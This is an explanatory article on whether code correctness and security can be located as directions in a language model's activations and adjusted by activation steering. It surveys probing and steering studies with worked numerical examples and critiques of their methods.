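# Whether code quality or another concept can be located and adjusted inside a language model

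## What it would mean to find a knob for a concept

A language model is a computer program that writes text, including code, one small piece at a time. An automatic training process, not a programmer, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the output is good, so nobody knows in advance where in those numbers a given concept is represented. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such models, have asked whether someone could find "code quality" there and increase it. If so, a programmer could get more correct or more secure code from an existing model without retraining it or rewording the request.

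### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in code, often single brackets and semicolons. It gives each token a list of numbers, called the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) worked with six open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every activation.

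A layer does not replace the activation that reaches it. It computes something from the activation and adds the result on top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer makes two additions. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's numbers separately:

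a′ = a + attention(a)

next a = a′ + MLP(a′)

After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector matches, the higher its probability of being the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can also add a vector to it. A vector added at layer 14 reaches the later layers just as layer 14's own output does, and it stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating it and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a single entry, such as number 1,207 of the 4,096, to represent correctness. If the stream represents correctness at all, it probably does so as a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the entries.

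### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis extends this guess to concepts in general. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one feature of the text and each x is how strongly that feature is present. They expect networks to work this way because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

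If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 concepts, and people have more than that. The proposed answer, called superposition, is that the directions need only be *almost* at right angles. A space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many such directions, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference, where one active feature looks like faint traces of others. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

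In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all the features and read each one back approximately with a simple weighted sum. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A decoder that may use nonlinear methods needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so simple read-outs need many more dimensions when many features are active together. A line of code plausibly has many active features, including its language, task, naming style, indentation depth and perhaps a bug.

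The linear representation hypothesis is still a working assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes it as the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods and says that much research takes it for granted. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), it is a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) draws a more practical distinction between a weak version, in which some features are roughly linear directions, and a strong version, in which nearly all are. Anyone looking for a correctness direction needs only the weak version, but it has to hold for correctness in particular, and success with other concepts doesn't guarantee that.

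The phrase "represented as a direction" is also somewhat vague. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as any factor of variation that someone can change in isolation, such as the language of a sentence when its meaning stays the same. They then separate three things that people had meant by a linear representation. The first is that pairs which differ only in the concept all differ along the same line. The second is that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected under idealised conditions, and they found supporting evidence in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Outside those conditions, one can be true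 without the others.

### From word arithmetic to steering

The practice predates the theory. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". By 2016 computer vision researchers were shifting generated faces along a direction for smiling. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered a language model by adding vectors, but had to find each one by optimisation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues found vectors without optimisation. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added the difference while the model continued a different text. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They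 called the technique activation addition. Later in 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a broader set of methods for reading and changing concepts in activations.

### Computing a vector and adding it

A vector from a single pair of words also captures any other differences between those words. To reduce this problem, researchers usually average over many contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs meant to differ only in the concept. For code, each pair is a correct and a faulty program for the same task. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The correct program checks for even positions, while the faulty one adds up the wrong numbers because it loops over positions 1, 3, 5 and so on.

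One runs the model on all the programs, records the activation at a chosen layer each time, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

Here "with" stands for the activations on correct programs and "without" for those on faulty ones. This is the difference in means. To steer, one adds a multiple of v to the activation at that layer while the model is generating:

a becomes a + αv

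The number α is the coefficient. A positive α should push towards correct code and a negative one towards faulty code.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two correct programs produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two faulty ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (2, 2), so v = (2, −1). Take a new activation at (2, 2), the average for faulty programs. With α = 0.5, the steering step adds (1, −0.5) and moves it to (3, 1.5), halfway between the two averages. With α = 1, the step would move it to (4, 1), the average for correct programs. With α = −1, it would move it to (0, 3), further from the correct programs than any faulty program in the sample.

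Suppose, however, that the second number tracks the length of the program. The faulty programs in this small sample happen to be longer, at 2 against 1, so the subtraction includes the difference in length as well as the bug. The same step with α = 0.5 therefore also lowers the second number from 2 to 1.5. If the steered model then writes better code, we cannot tell from the improvement alone whether changing the first number or the second caused it.

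In the example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the faulty program is a six-line loop and the correct one is a two-line function, so the pair differs in length and style as well as correctness. Such differences cancel over many pairs only if the longer program is correct about as often as it is faulty. Park and colleagues' definition requires the two halves of a pair to agree on every concept that can vary independently of the target. Their guarantee that adding the vector doesn't change other concepts depends on this requirement, and they concede that prompts that satisfy it directly are hard to find.

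### Features first, names afterwards

With difference in means, researchers start with a named concept and look for a vector. With the main alternative, a sparse autoencoder, they find the vectors first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from many activations, without labels, to rewrite each one as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. These items are called features, and each has a direction and, on any given token, a strength. Someone then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strong.

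Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. They found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and features for errors in code. A sparse autoencoder needs no contrast pairs, so it can find concepts that no one thought to look for. It can also miss a concept that someone wants, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete. A person has to guess what each feature represents after it is found, whereas with contrast pairs the concept is chosen in advance but the vector may contain something extra, like length in the example.

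### Five tests for a knob

Both routes produce a candidate vector and a claim about what it represents. "Knob" is a useful word for a candidate that is readable, causal, graded, specific and general. Published studies often establish one or two of these properties but describe the result in terms that suggest all five.

A candidate direction is *readable* if someone can detect the concept from the activations alone. To test this, researchers project the activations of new programs onto the direction and check whether correct programs score higher than faulty ones. A common measure is the chance that a random correct program outscores a random faulty one, which is 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one.

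A vector is *causal* if changing it changes what the model does. Showing this requires an intervention, and preferably a control, such as a random vector of comparable strength, because almost any sufficiently strong intervention will change the output somehow. Even a clear result shows only that the vector is one way to produce the effect, since quite different vectors can produce the same effect.

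A direction that accurately detects a concept may not be useful for adjusting it, as the two-dimensional example shows. A correct and a faulty program both have a 3 as their first number, so that number can't fully separate the classes. The second number is 1 for every correct program and 2 for every faulty one, so the most accurate detector uses it alone. If the second number is length, this "correctness probe" measures only length, and steering toward "correct" would make programs shorter.

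Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this gap in real models. They defined a family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how widely examples of the same class scatter, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that one can vary. When λ is very large, w is the plain difference in means. As λ shrinks, w turns away from the directions in which examples of one class scatter, which makes for a better detector. In the toy example w starts out along (2, −1), passes through (1, −1) at λ = 1, and approaches (0, −1), the pure length detector. Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along the whole family in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for sentiment. In all six combinations the best detector was not the best steering direction, and steering worked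 better nearer the difference in means. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases. Neither concept has to do with code, so the size of the gap for correctness is an open question, but a correctness probe with a high score clearly needs a separate steering experiment before anyone calls it a lever.

Garg and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory. In their framework, a concept has one vector along which the network stores it and another that reads it out, and the two can differ. The important condition is that the read-out vector for one concept is nearly at right angles to the storage vectors of the others.

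The third test is whether the effect is *graded*, meaning that a larger coefficient gives more of the concept and a negative one gives less. A push that has no effect until it is large enough to wreck the output fails this test. Reported coefficients are hard to compare because their units vary. If v is the raw difference in means, α = 1 is one full step from the average faulty program to the average correct one. Other researchers first rescale v to length one, so the same α can be a small push in one model and a very large one in another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scale every push to the length of the activation it changes.

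A candidate is *specific* if little else changes when someone turns it. To measure this, Sadeghi and Becker compute the model's next-token probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without the added vector. They then average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zero means that the vector has no effect on neutral text. They compare all directions at the same small divergence, so that no direction scores better merely because it disturbs the model more. They warn that equal disturbance on neutral text need not mean equal disturbance on the task. This is a serious limitation for code, because a vector might barely affect encyclopedia sentences and still disrupt indentation in Python.

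Last, a candidate is *general* if it works on tasks and prompts other than the ones that produced it. A vector computed from short Python exercises should also be useful in longer programs, in other programming languages and with differently worded requests. If it isn't, the researcher may have found a property of the exercises rather than the concept.

### Why code is a good test case and a hard one

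Code has the advantage that researchers can run it. Ribeiro and colleagues define correctness as adherence to the problem specification, and they label a program correct if it passes the reference test suite and faulty if it fails. Truthfulness has no equally firm test, because somebody has to judge each answer against the world. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried, but two research groups using the same tests will agree on its label.

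Tests also provide the standard measure of success. For each task the model generates n programs, of which c pass. The share c/n, averaged over all tasks, is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt works. The general version, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts works:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. If 4 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67. For steering, pass@1 is the figure to watch, because a programmer with a coding assistant usually wants the first suggestion to be right.

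Faults in code are often local, too. Wendlinger and colleagues point out that a single call can make a program insecure. For example, C code might call gets, which does not limit how much input it accepts, instead of fgets, which does. With a fault like this, researchers know at which token to look for a change in the activations.

The same locality makes code easy to break. One misplaced bracket can stop a program from running, whereas a paragraph of prose stays readable with an odd word in it. Wendlinger and colleagues report that in early trials their interventions sometimes made the model repeat tokens, and that they had expected steering to fail on code for this reason. The evidence is also limited by scale. Changing activations requires access to the inside of the model, and most of the code studies use open models of 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. Wendlinger and colleagues say they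 are confident that their results carry over to larger models, but they base this on other people's findings about similar concepts and did not test it.

The word "quality" is a harder problem because it covers at least correctness, security and readability, which vary independently. A program can pass every test and still let an attacker read the database, and a secure program can be unreadable. By Park and colleagues' definition, these are therefore separate concepts. Contrast pairs for "quality" as a whole would produce a blend of them, in proportions that depend on which faults the pairs happened to include.

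Some evidence suggests that models represent security and correctness separately. Wendlinger and colleagues computed a vector for each concept in five models and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values ranged from 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, while security vectors from Python and C++ had similarities of at least 0.85 in every model. However, Park and colleagues showed that training leaves the geometry of a model's internal vector space partly undetermined, so the angles between concept directions can change without affecting the model's outputs. A low cosine similarity therefore suggests that two concepts are separate but cannot prove it.

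Measuring only one part of quality can also give a very misleading result. As a comparison for their steering method, Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment stressing security in front of the code and let StarCoder2-7B, an open code model, continue. About 82 per cent of the distinct programs that compiled counted as secure, but pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt passes the tests, was about 20 per cent. The researchers found that the model had often written nothing but comments.

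## Reading code correctness from a model's hidden states

Correctness can be adjusted inside a model only if the model's activations differ between correct and faulty programs. The main evidence that they do comes from the 2025 study by Ribeiro, Devanbu, Spiess and Nadi, which supplied the example of the odd numbers at even positions. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B is a general model, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B specialise in code.

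### From contrast pairs to a score

The tasks came from two benchmarks, which are public collections of programming tasks with tests. HumanEval has 164 short problems like those in job interviews, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that require outside libraries such as numpy and pandas. Both provide a reference solution for every task, which the researchers used as the correct half of each contrast pair. For the faulty half, they used other language models' programs for the same task that had failed its tests.

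They then followed a recipe from representation engineering. They gave the model a task and a program, without mentioning whether the program was correct, and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer. Within each pair they subtracted one activation from the other. To turn the many differences into one direction, they used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that subtracts the average from a set of vectors and then finds the line along which the remainders vary most. A line has two ends, so they called "correct" the end towards which most of the correct programs lay. They did this for every layer and kept the layer whose direction best separated a second set of pairs. The score of a new program is the dot product of its activation h and the direction v:

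score = h · v

Fitting a direction takes seconds. One variant needed only five tasks.

### One correct program among four

For the main test, Ribeiro and Devanbu took the reference solution and three failed attempts for each task, and checked whether the reference solution had the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. They compared the direction with two signals that don't require access to activations. One is the average probability the model assigns to the program's tokens. The other is the model's stated confidence when asked how correct the program is, either on a seven-step scale or as true or false.

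On BigCodeBench, the direction picked out the reference solution in 50 to 56 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 24 to 41 per cent for stated confidence and about 5 or 6 per cent for token probability. On HumanEval, the figures were 41 to 61 per cent for the direction, 7 to 41 per cent for stated confidence and 21 to 37 per cent for token probability.

The 5 per cent figure is far below chance, which means that on BigCodeBench the models systematically assigned the reference solutions lower probability than the failed attempts. This is probably because the failed attempts came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and were written the way language models tend to write, while the reference solutions came from elsewhere. A detector of reference-solution style could therefore score 100 per cent on the test without containing any information about correctness. Ribeiro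 and Devanbu acknowledge the general problem and leave open whether the models have learned something deep about the logic of code or only surface patterns that correlate with correctness.

### Ranking a model's own programs

A second experiment in the same study removes the difference in authorship by having each model write ten programs for every task. The researchers then ranked each set of ten by score. They have a similar use in mind for coding assistants, which could generate several programs in the background and show only the best.

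They report that ranking improved on pass@1 by an average of 21.3 per cent on HumanEval and 51.1 per cent on BigCodeBench. These are relative gains, and by the same calculation choosing at random "improves" BigCodeBench results by 32.5 per cent. That is possible only if the average includes cases where a developer may try several programs from the top of the list. For a developer who wants one program, the relevant number is how often the top-ranked program passes. On 367 BigCodeBench tasks, the percentages were:

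| Model | Random choice | Direction from BigCodeBench | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

MBPP+ is a benchmark of beginners' exercises, and a language model wrote the synthetic tasks. The direction from BigCodeBench itself did worse than random choice for all four models. The other two directions mostly did a little better than random. These percentages represent few tasks, because the researchers had kept only those that three much larger models had failed. Mistral's 1.4 per cent is five tasks and its 3.5 per cent is thirteen. Ribeiro and Devanbu say that only a few of their ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

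Generating a single program with less randomness takes less computation than ranking ten, and did at least as well in these tests. The researchers had set the models to choose tokens quite randomly so that they would produce ten different programs. When they reduced the randomness and took one program, OpenCoder passed 11.4 per cent of the tasks and Qwen 7.4 per cent, more than any ranking method achieved with its top program. On HumanEval, Qwen's top-ranked program passed 85.1 per cent of the time, against 64.5 per cent for a random one, but a single low-randomness attempt also scored 85.1 per cent.

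### How much depends on the recipe

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the signal was a robust property of the models or an artefact of one extraction method. They kept the four models, the two benchmarks and the one-in-four choice. They varied the method for computing the direction, the tokens from which they took activations, the prompt wording and the fitting data, which gave 576 configurations.

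The choice was between PCA and the difference in means, which can give very different directions. To extend the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose that in three pairs the correct program's first number is always 2 higher than the faulty one's, while the difference in the second number, program length, varies. Subtracting faulty from correct gives (2, −5), (2, −1) and (2, 3). The difference in means is their average, (2, −1), the same vector as before. PCA first subtracts this average, which removes the constant difference of 2 and leaves (0, −4), (0, 0) and (0, 4). It then returns (0, 1), a direction that reflects only program length.

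Real data are less extreme, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same trade-off. PCA misses correctness if some other property varies more between the two halves of the pairs. Difference in means captures correctness, but also includes everything else that differs systematically between the halves. Difference in means was generally better in their experiments, and the choice between the two methods was the only one where the same option did better on both benchmarks.

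On BigCodeBench, the original set-up scored 40 to 43 per cent across the four models. The best configuration scored 71 to 77 per cent. It used difference in means, a neutral prompt, and the average activation over all the tokens of the program instead of the activation at the last token. (The 40 to 43 per cent is lower than the 50 to 56 per cent of the 2025 study. Ribeiro and colleagues did reproduce the earlier figures, but for the new experiments they changed the format of the prompts, which probably accounts for the gap.)

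The best configuration on one benchmark did poorly on the other, so the 77 per cent result is weaker evidence for a correctness direction than it would seem alone. With difference in means and a neutral prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 per cent on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48 to 54 per cent. On HumanEval the last token did better, with 65 to 75 per cent against 50 to 64 per cent for the average.

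The researchers measured this dependence with an analysis of variance, which divides the spread in accuracy among the individual choices and their combinations. For directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, the benchmark alone explained less than 1 per cent of the spread, so neither benchmark was much easier overall. The benchmark and its combinations with other choices together explained about 47 per cent. Someone who wants to extract the signal therefore has to know the benchmark to make the right choices.

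The directions also transferred poorly between sets of tasks. Averaged over configurations, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52 per cent with directions from other BigCodeBench tasks, 35 per cent with directions from MBPP+, and 22 per cent, no better than guessing, with directions from synthetic tasks. On HumanEval, accuracy fell less, from 50 per cent to 43 and 42 per cent. A direction that represents correctness in general should not depend so heavily on which tasks it came from.

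Together with these results, the ranking table suggests that the BigCodeBench direction may mostly detect reference solutions. When a reference solution is among the candidates, this direction beats the directions from other data by a wide margin. When the same model wrote all the candidates, it does worse than those directions and worse than chance. The success of averaging over tokens is also consistent with this explanation, since style is present in every line of a program, whereas averaging dilutes the trace of a single wrong operator. Ribeiro and Devanbu explain part of the pattern differently, suggesting that a model's correctness signal may be more consistent on programs it wrote itself. Neither study tests a direction for authorship alongside the one for correctness, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

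### Programs that differ only in the fault

One way to reduce unwanted differences within pairs is to make the incorrect program by editing the correct one. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced single faults into reference solutions, for example by changing == to !=, replacing a 5 with a 6 or deleting a statement. They used 20 kinds of edit and kept only the altered programs, or mutants, that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. The two programs in each pair have the same author and style and almost the same length. In a second version of the experiment, they added mutants that a larger Qwen model had rewritten to change surface features, such as variable names, while keeping the fault.

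The researchers expected a cleaner direction. On new pairs of the same kind, the directions separated originals from mutants with an accuracy of 83.3 per cent on BigCodeBench and 71.6 per cent on HumanEval, so the activations do reflect small faults. But when the researchers used these directions for the one-in-four choice, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 19.6 per cent, below chance. Difference-in-means directions from ordinary pairs averaged 56.7 per cent on the same tasks. The loss on HumanEval was small, from 52.8 per cent to 47.6. Adding the rewritten mutants hardly changed either result.

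Part of the failure on BigCodeBench came from choosing the wrong layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using BigCodeBench candidates instead of mutants, accuracy rose to 32.9 per cent, still far below the figure for the ordinary pairs. They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independently written programs, which can differ in algorithm and structure. They also concede that their artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes models make.

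A score below chance could also arise if the direction detects odd code rather than incorrect code. Mutants often contain something odd, such as a condition that can never be true, so such a direction would separate them from the originals without comparing either to the task. But the token probabilities in the 2025 study suggest that BigCodeBench's reference solutions are also unusual text to a language model, so the direction would tend to score them below fluent failed attempts. The mutant experiment doesn't test this explanation, which would be worth testing because odd code and incorrect code overlap only partly.

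### Predicting success before the code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded the activation earlier, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any code. He gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of algorithmic programming challenges. The model wrote one program per task, and about 40 per cent of the programs passed the tests. He then trained a linear probe on 80 per cent of the tasks to predict from the activation alone whether the program would pass, and tested it on the rest. He repeated this with 50 random splits.

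He reports the result as an AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC). As in the previous section, this is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two tasks that the model solves have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two that it fails have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a solved task and a failed one, the solved task scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. The curve in the name plots the share of solved tasks that score above a cut-off against the share of failed tasks that do, for every possible cut-off. Because the AUC covers all cut-offs, there is no need to choose how high a score must be to count as a prediction of success.

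Di Cicco's probe had an AUC of 0.881. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so he checked whether the probe was only measuring length. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.657. For each of the activation's 2,560 numbers, he fitted a straight line that predicts it from prompt length. He subtracted these predictions and trained the probe again on what remained. The AUC was 0.842, so length explains little of the signal.

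Length is only a rough proxy for difficulty, though. LiveCodeBench has easy, medium and hard tasks, and Di Cicco did not adjust for these levels. His title refers to code correctness, but he reads the activation before the model has written any code. If the model worked out part of a solution while processing the prompt, the activation could contain information about the coming program, but it may contain only how hard the task is for this model. One program per task is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

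Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They also trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, but compared them with both a length baseline and a predictor that uses only the prompt's words, giving rare words more weight. On LiveCodeBench, the probes predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass with AUCs of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.81 for three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The word-based predictor had AUCs of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.83. So most of what the probes could predict was also predictable from the task's vocabulary, which did slightly better for one model. This makes Di Cicco's length baseline of 0.657 very lenient.

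Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the signal as how difficult a problem is for the particular model. On competition mathematics, where they had data on student performance, they could predict both human difficulty and the model's success rate from the same activations, and the two were distinct. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, success became harder to predict when the model reasoned at greater length before answering. This may be because the outcome then depends more on what happens after the prompt.

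### Easy tasks and correct programs

With several programs per task, researchers can check whether a score distinguishes programs or only tasks. For example, an easy task might have nine correct programs and one faulty one, and a hard task one correct program and nine faulty ones. A probe that scores every program for the easy task 1 and every program for the hard task 0 has an AUC of 0.90 over all 100 pairs of a correct and a faulty program. Within each task, its AUC is 0.5 because all the scores are equal, so the probe is useless for choosing a program.

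In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured how well correctness can be predicted both across all pairs of programs and within tasks. They used gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which are larger than the models in most of this work. Each model wrote ten programs per task, then processed each program together with a question asking whether it was correct. The researchers tried several prediction methods, including the PCA method of Ribeiro and Devanbu. When they fitted a predictor on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested it on another, such as Java, the AUC over all pairs was between 0.67 and 0.81. Within tasks, it was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method and both models. Most of the predictors' apparent performance came from identifying tasks on which the model usually fails.

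The within-task signal was stronger for gpt-oss-20b when the language stayed the same, with the fitted predictors reaching 0.69 to 0.78, but they lost this advantage when the language changed. For Qwen3-Coder-30B under a change of language, the best within-task predictor was the probability of "Yes" in the model's answer, at 0.629, which doesn't require any activations. The models' yes-or-no verdicts on their own programs were also only moderately accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 74 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

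Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the answers can still differ in other ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a reasoning task without code, a probe on the early part of an answer scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74 per cent of pairs. But in 78 per cent of the 237 pairs in one set, the correct answer also stated its conclusion later, and the probe's signal followed this timing. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matches or beats probes on hidden states in the usual set-up, where the model generates the answers.

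If a probe's signal reflects the program itself, it should help locate the fault. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this by automatically repairing faulty programs and marking the lines that changed. His probes reached an AUC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench for whole programs, but they were much worse at finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and faulty programs. In programs known to be faulty, the top three lines included the point of failure in up to 81 per cent of cases, whereas three random lines of a ten-line program would include a given line 30 per cent of the time. This is some of the better evidence that activations contain information about particular faults, though it doesn't rule out that the probe merely detects unusual lines.

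### Why a good reading is not yet a knob

A probe with a high score could be detecting that a program is correct, that its task is easy, or that its text looks like a reference solution. Steering the model towards "easy task" might produce shorter, less careful code, if that is what the model writes for easy tasks. Steering it towards the look of a reference solution would change the code's style, perhaps towards the compact one-line expressions that benchmark authors like, but could leave every bug in place. Only a direction that tracks whether the program does what the task requires is a candidate for steering the model towards correct code. The evidence for such a direction is the within-task signal, which is real but small and often fails to carry over to new data.

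Even with a perfect detector, researchers would need a separate steering experiment, because the model's later layers may not use the information the detector picks up. They may also use it for something other than writing code, such as answering a question about the program. In that case, steering along the detector's direction while the model writes would make it more likely to call its program correct, without changing the program.

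Campos and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch in gpt-oss-20b, where part of the activation controls the model's judgment of a program but contains almost no information about whether that judgment is right. They searched for a six-dimensional part of the activation that determines the model's "Yes" or "No" about a program. To test a candidate, they copied that part from one run into another and checked whether the second run then gave the first run's answer. In layers 17 to 21, the copy produced the intended answer 91 to 95 per cent of the time. But when they used the same six dimensions to predict whether the model's verdict was right on programs in a new language, the AUC was 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with six random dimensions. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, the layers where copying worked best did contain information about whether the verdict was right.

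## Adding a vector to get correct or secure code

To find out whether a direction can improve code, researchers add it to the model's activations while the model writes, then test the programs. Unlike probing, this can change the model's output. All the results below come from open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, which are small compared with the models behind commercial coding assistants.

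### Correctness in Qwen2.5-Coder

The strongest positive claim about correctness comes from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers used contrasting examples to extract a correctness direction from two versions of the open code model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Adding this direction to the residual stream raised pass@1 on the beginners' exercises of MBPP+ by up to 15.6 per cent in the smaller model and 11.0 per cent in the larger one. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9 and 11.7 per cent respectively. The researchers conclude that correctness lies along a single axis, which the model uses when it writes code.

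The abstract gives the changes in per cent, which could mean percentage points or relative changes. If a model passes 60 per cent of the tasks, a gain of 15.6 percentage points would raise its pass rate to 75.6 per cent, while a relative gain of 15.6 per cent would raise it to only about 69.4 per cent.

"As much as" also indicates that the figure is the best of several results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 28 layers, so trying five coefficients at each layer would give 140 settings. Even if none really helped, the best would probably beat the unsteered model by chance. A fair test requires choosing the layer and coefficient on one set of tasks and measuring pass@1 on another, and the abstract includes no mention of such a split.

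A change in pass@1 is also a net figure. A gain of 10 points can mean that the vector repaired 10 programs in 100 and broke none, or that it repaired 25 and broke 15. The abstract gives no count of broken programs, and that count can be high. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering with a sparse autoencoder feature repaired 4.04 per cent of faulty programs and broke 14.66 per cent of correct ones.

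A vector could also raise pass@1 by making the model choose its tokens less randomly, without representing correctness. Ribeiro and Devanbu's experiments showed that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solves many more HumanEval tasks when only this randomness is reduced. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered one at low randomness would show whether this explains the improvement.

The drops in pass@1 from subtracting the direction are weaker evidence than the gains from adding it, because an arbitrary change to the model is more likely to break code than to improve it. A drop is weak evidence unless random vectors of the same length cause a smaller one.

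### A correctness vector that only does harm

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, also steered for correctness on MBPP+ and got no gain. They used diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. These models are a promising place to use a correctness signal because it could appear while the program can still change.

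For each task, the researchers took the difference in means between the model's own passing and failing attempts. Because the same model wrote both for the same task, this removes two of the confounds from the previous section, differences in author and task. In DiffuCoder-7B, the resulting direction ranked a passing attempt above a failing one for the same task with an AUC of 0.842. That figure comes from only 19 tasks, and a simple confidence measure computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.838.

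Without steering, DiffuCoder's pass@1 was 0.433. Ten random vectors of the same length left it almost unchanged, at 0.429 on average. It fell to 0.388 with the correctness vector added and to 0.298 with the vector subtracted. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 with the vector added, and 5 with it subtracted. It also solved 15 when the vector was added only at positions that were still blank.

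Subtracting the direction did much more damage than random vectors did, so it has a causal effect, but only a harmful one. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict of "correct" is too coarse to repair programs. A program may fail because it has a wrong loop limit, never updates a variable, or uses the wrong algorithm. Each failure needs a different edit, and an average over all the failures doesn't contain any of those edits. They also raise the possibility that later layers partly undo the change.

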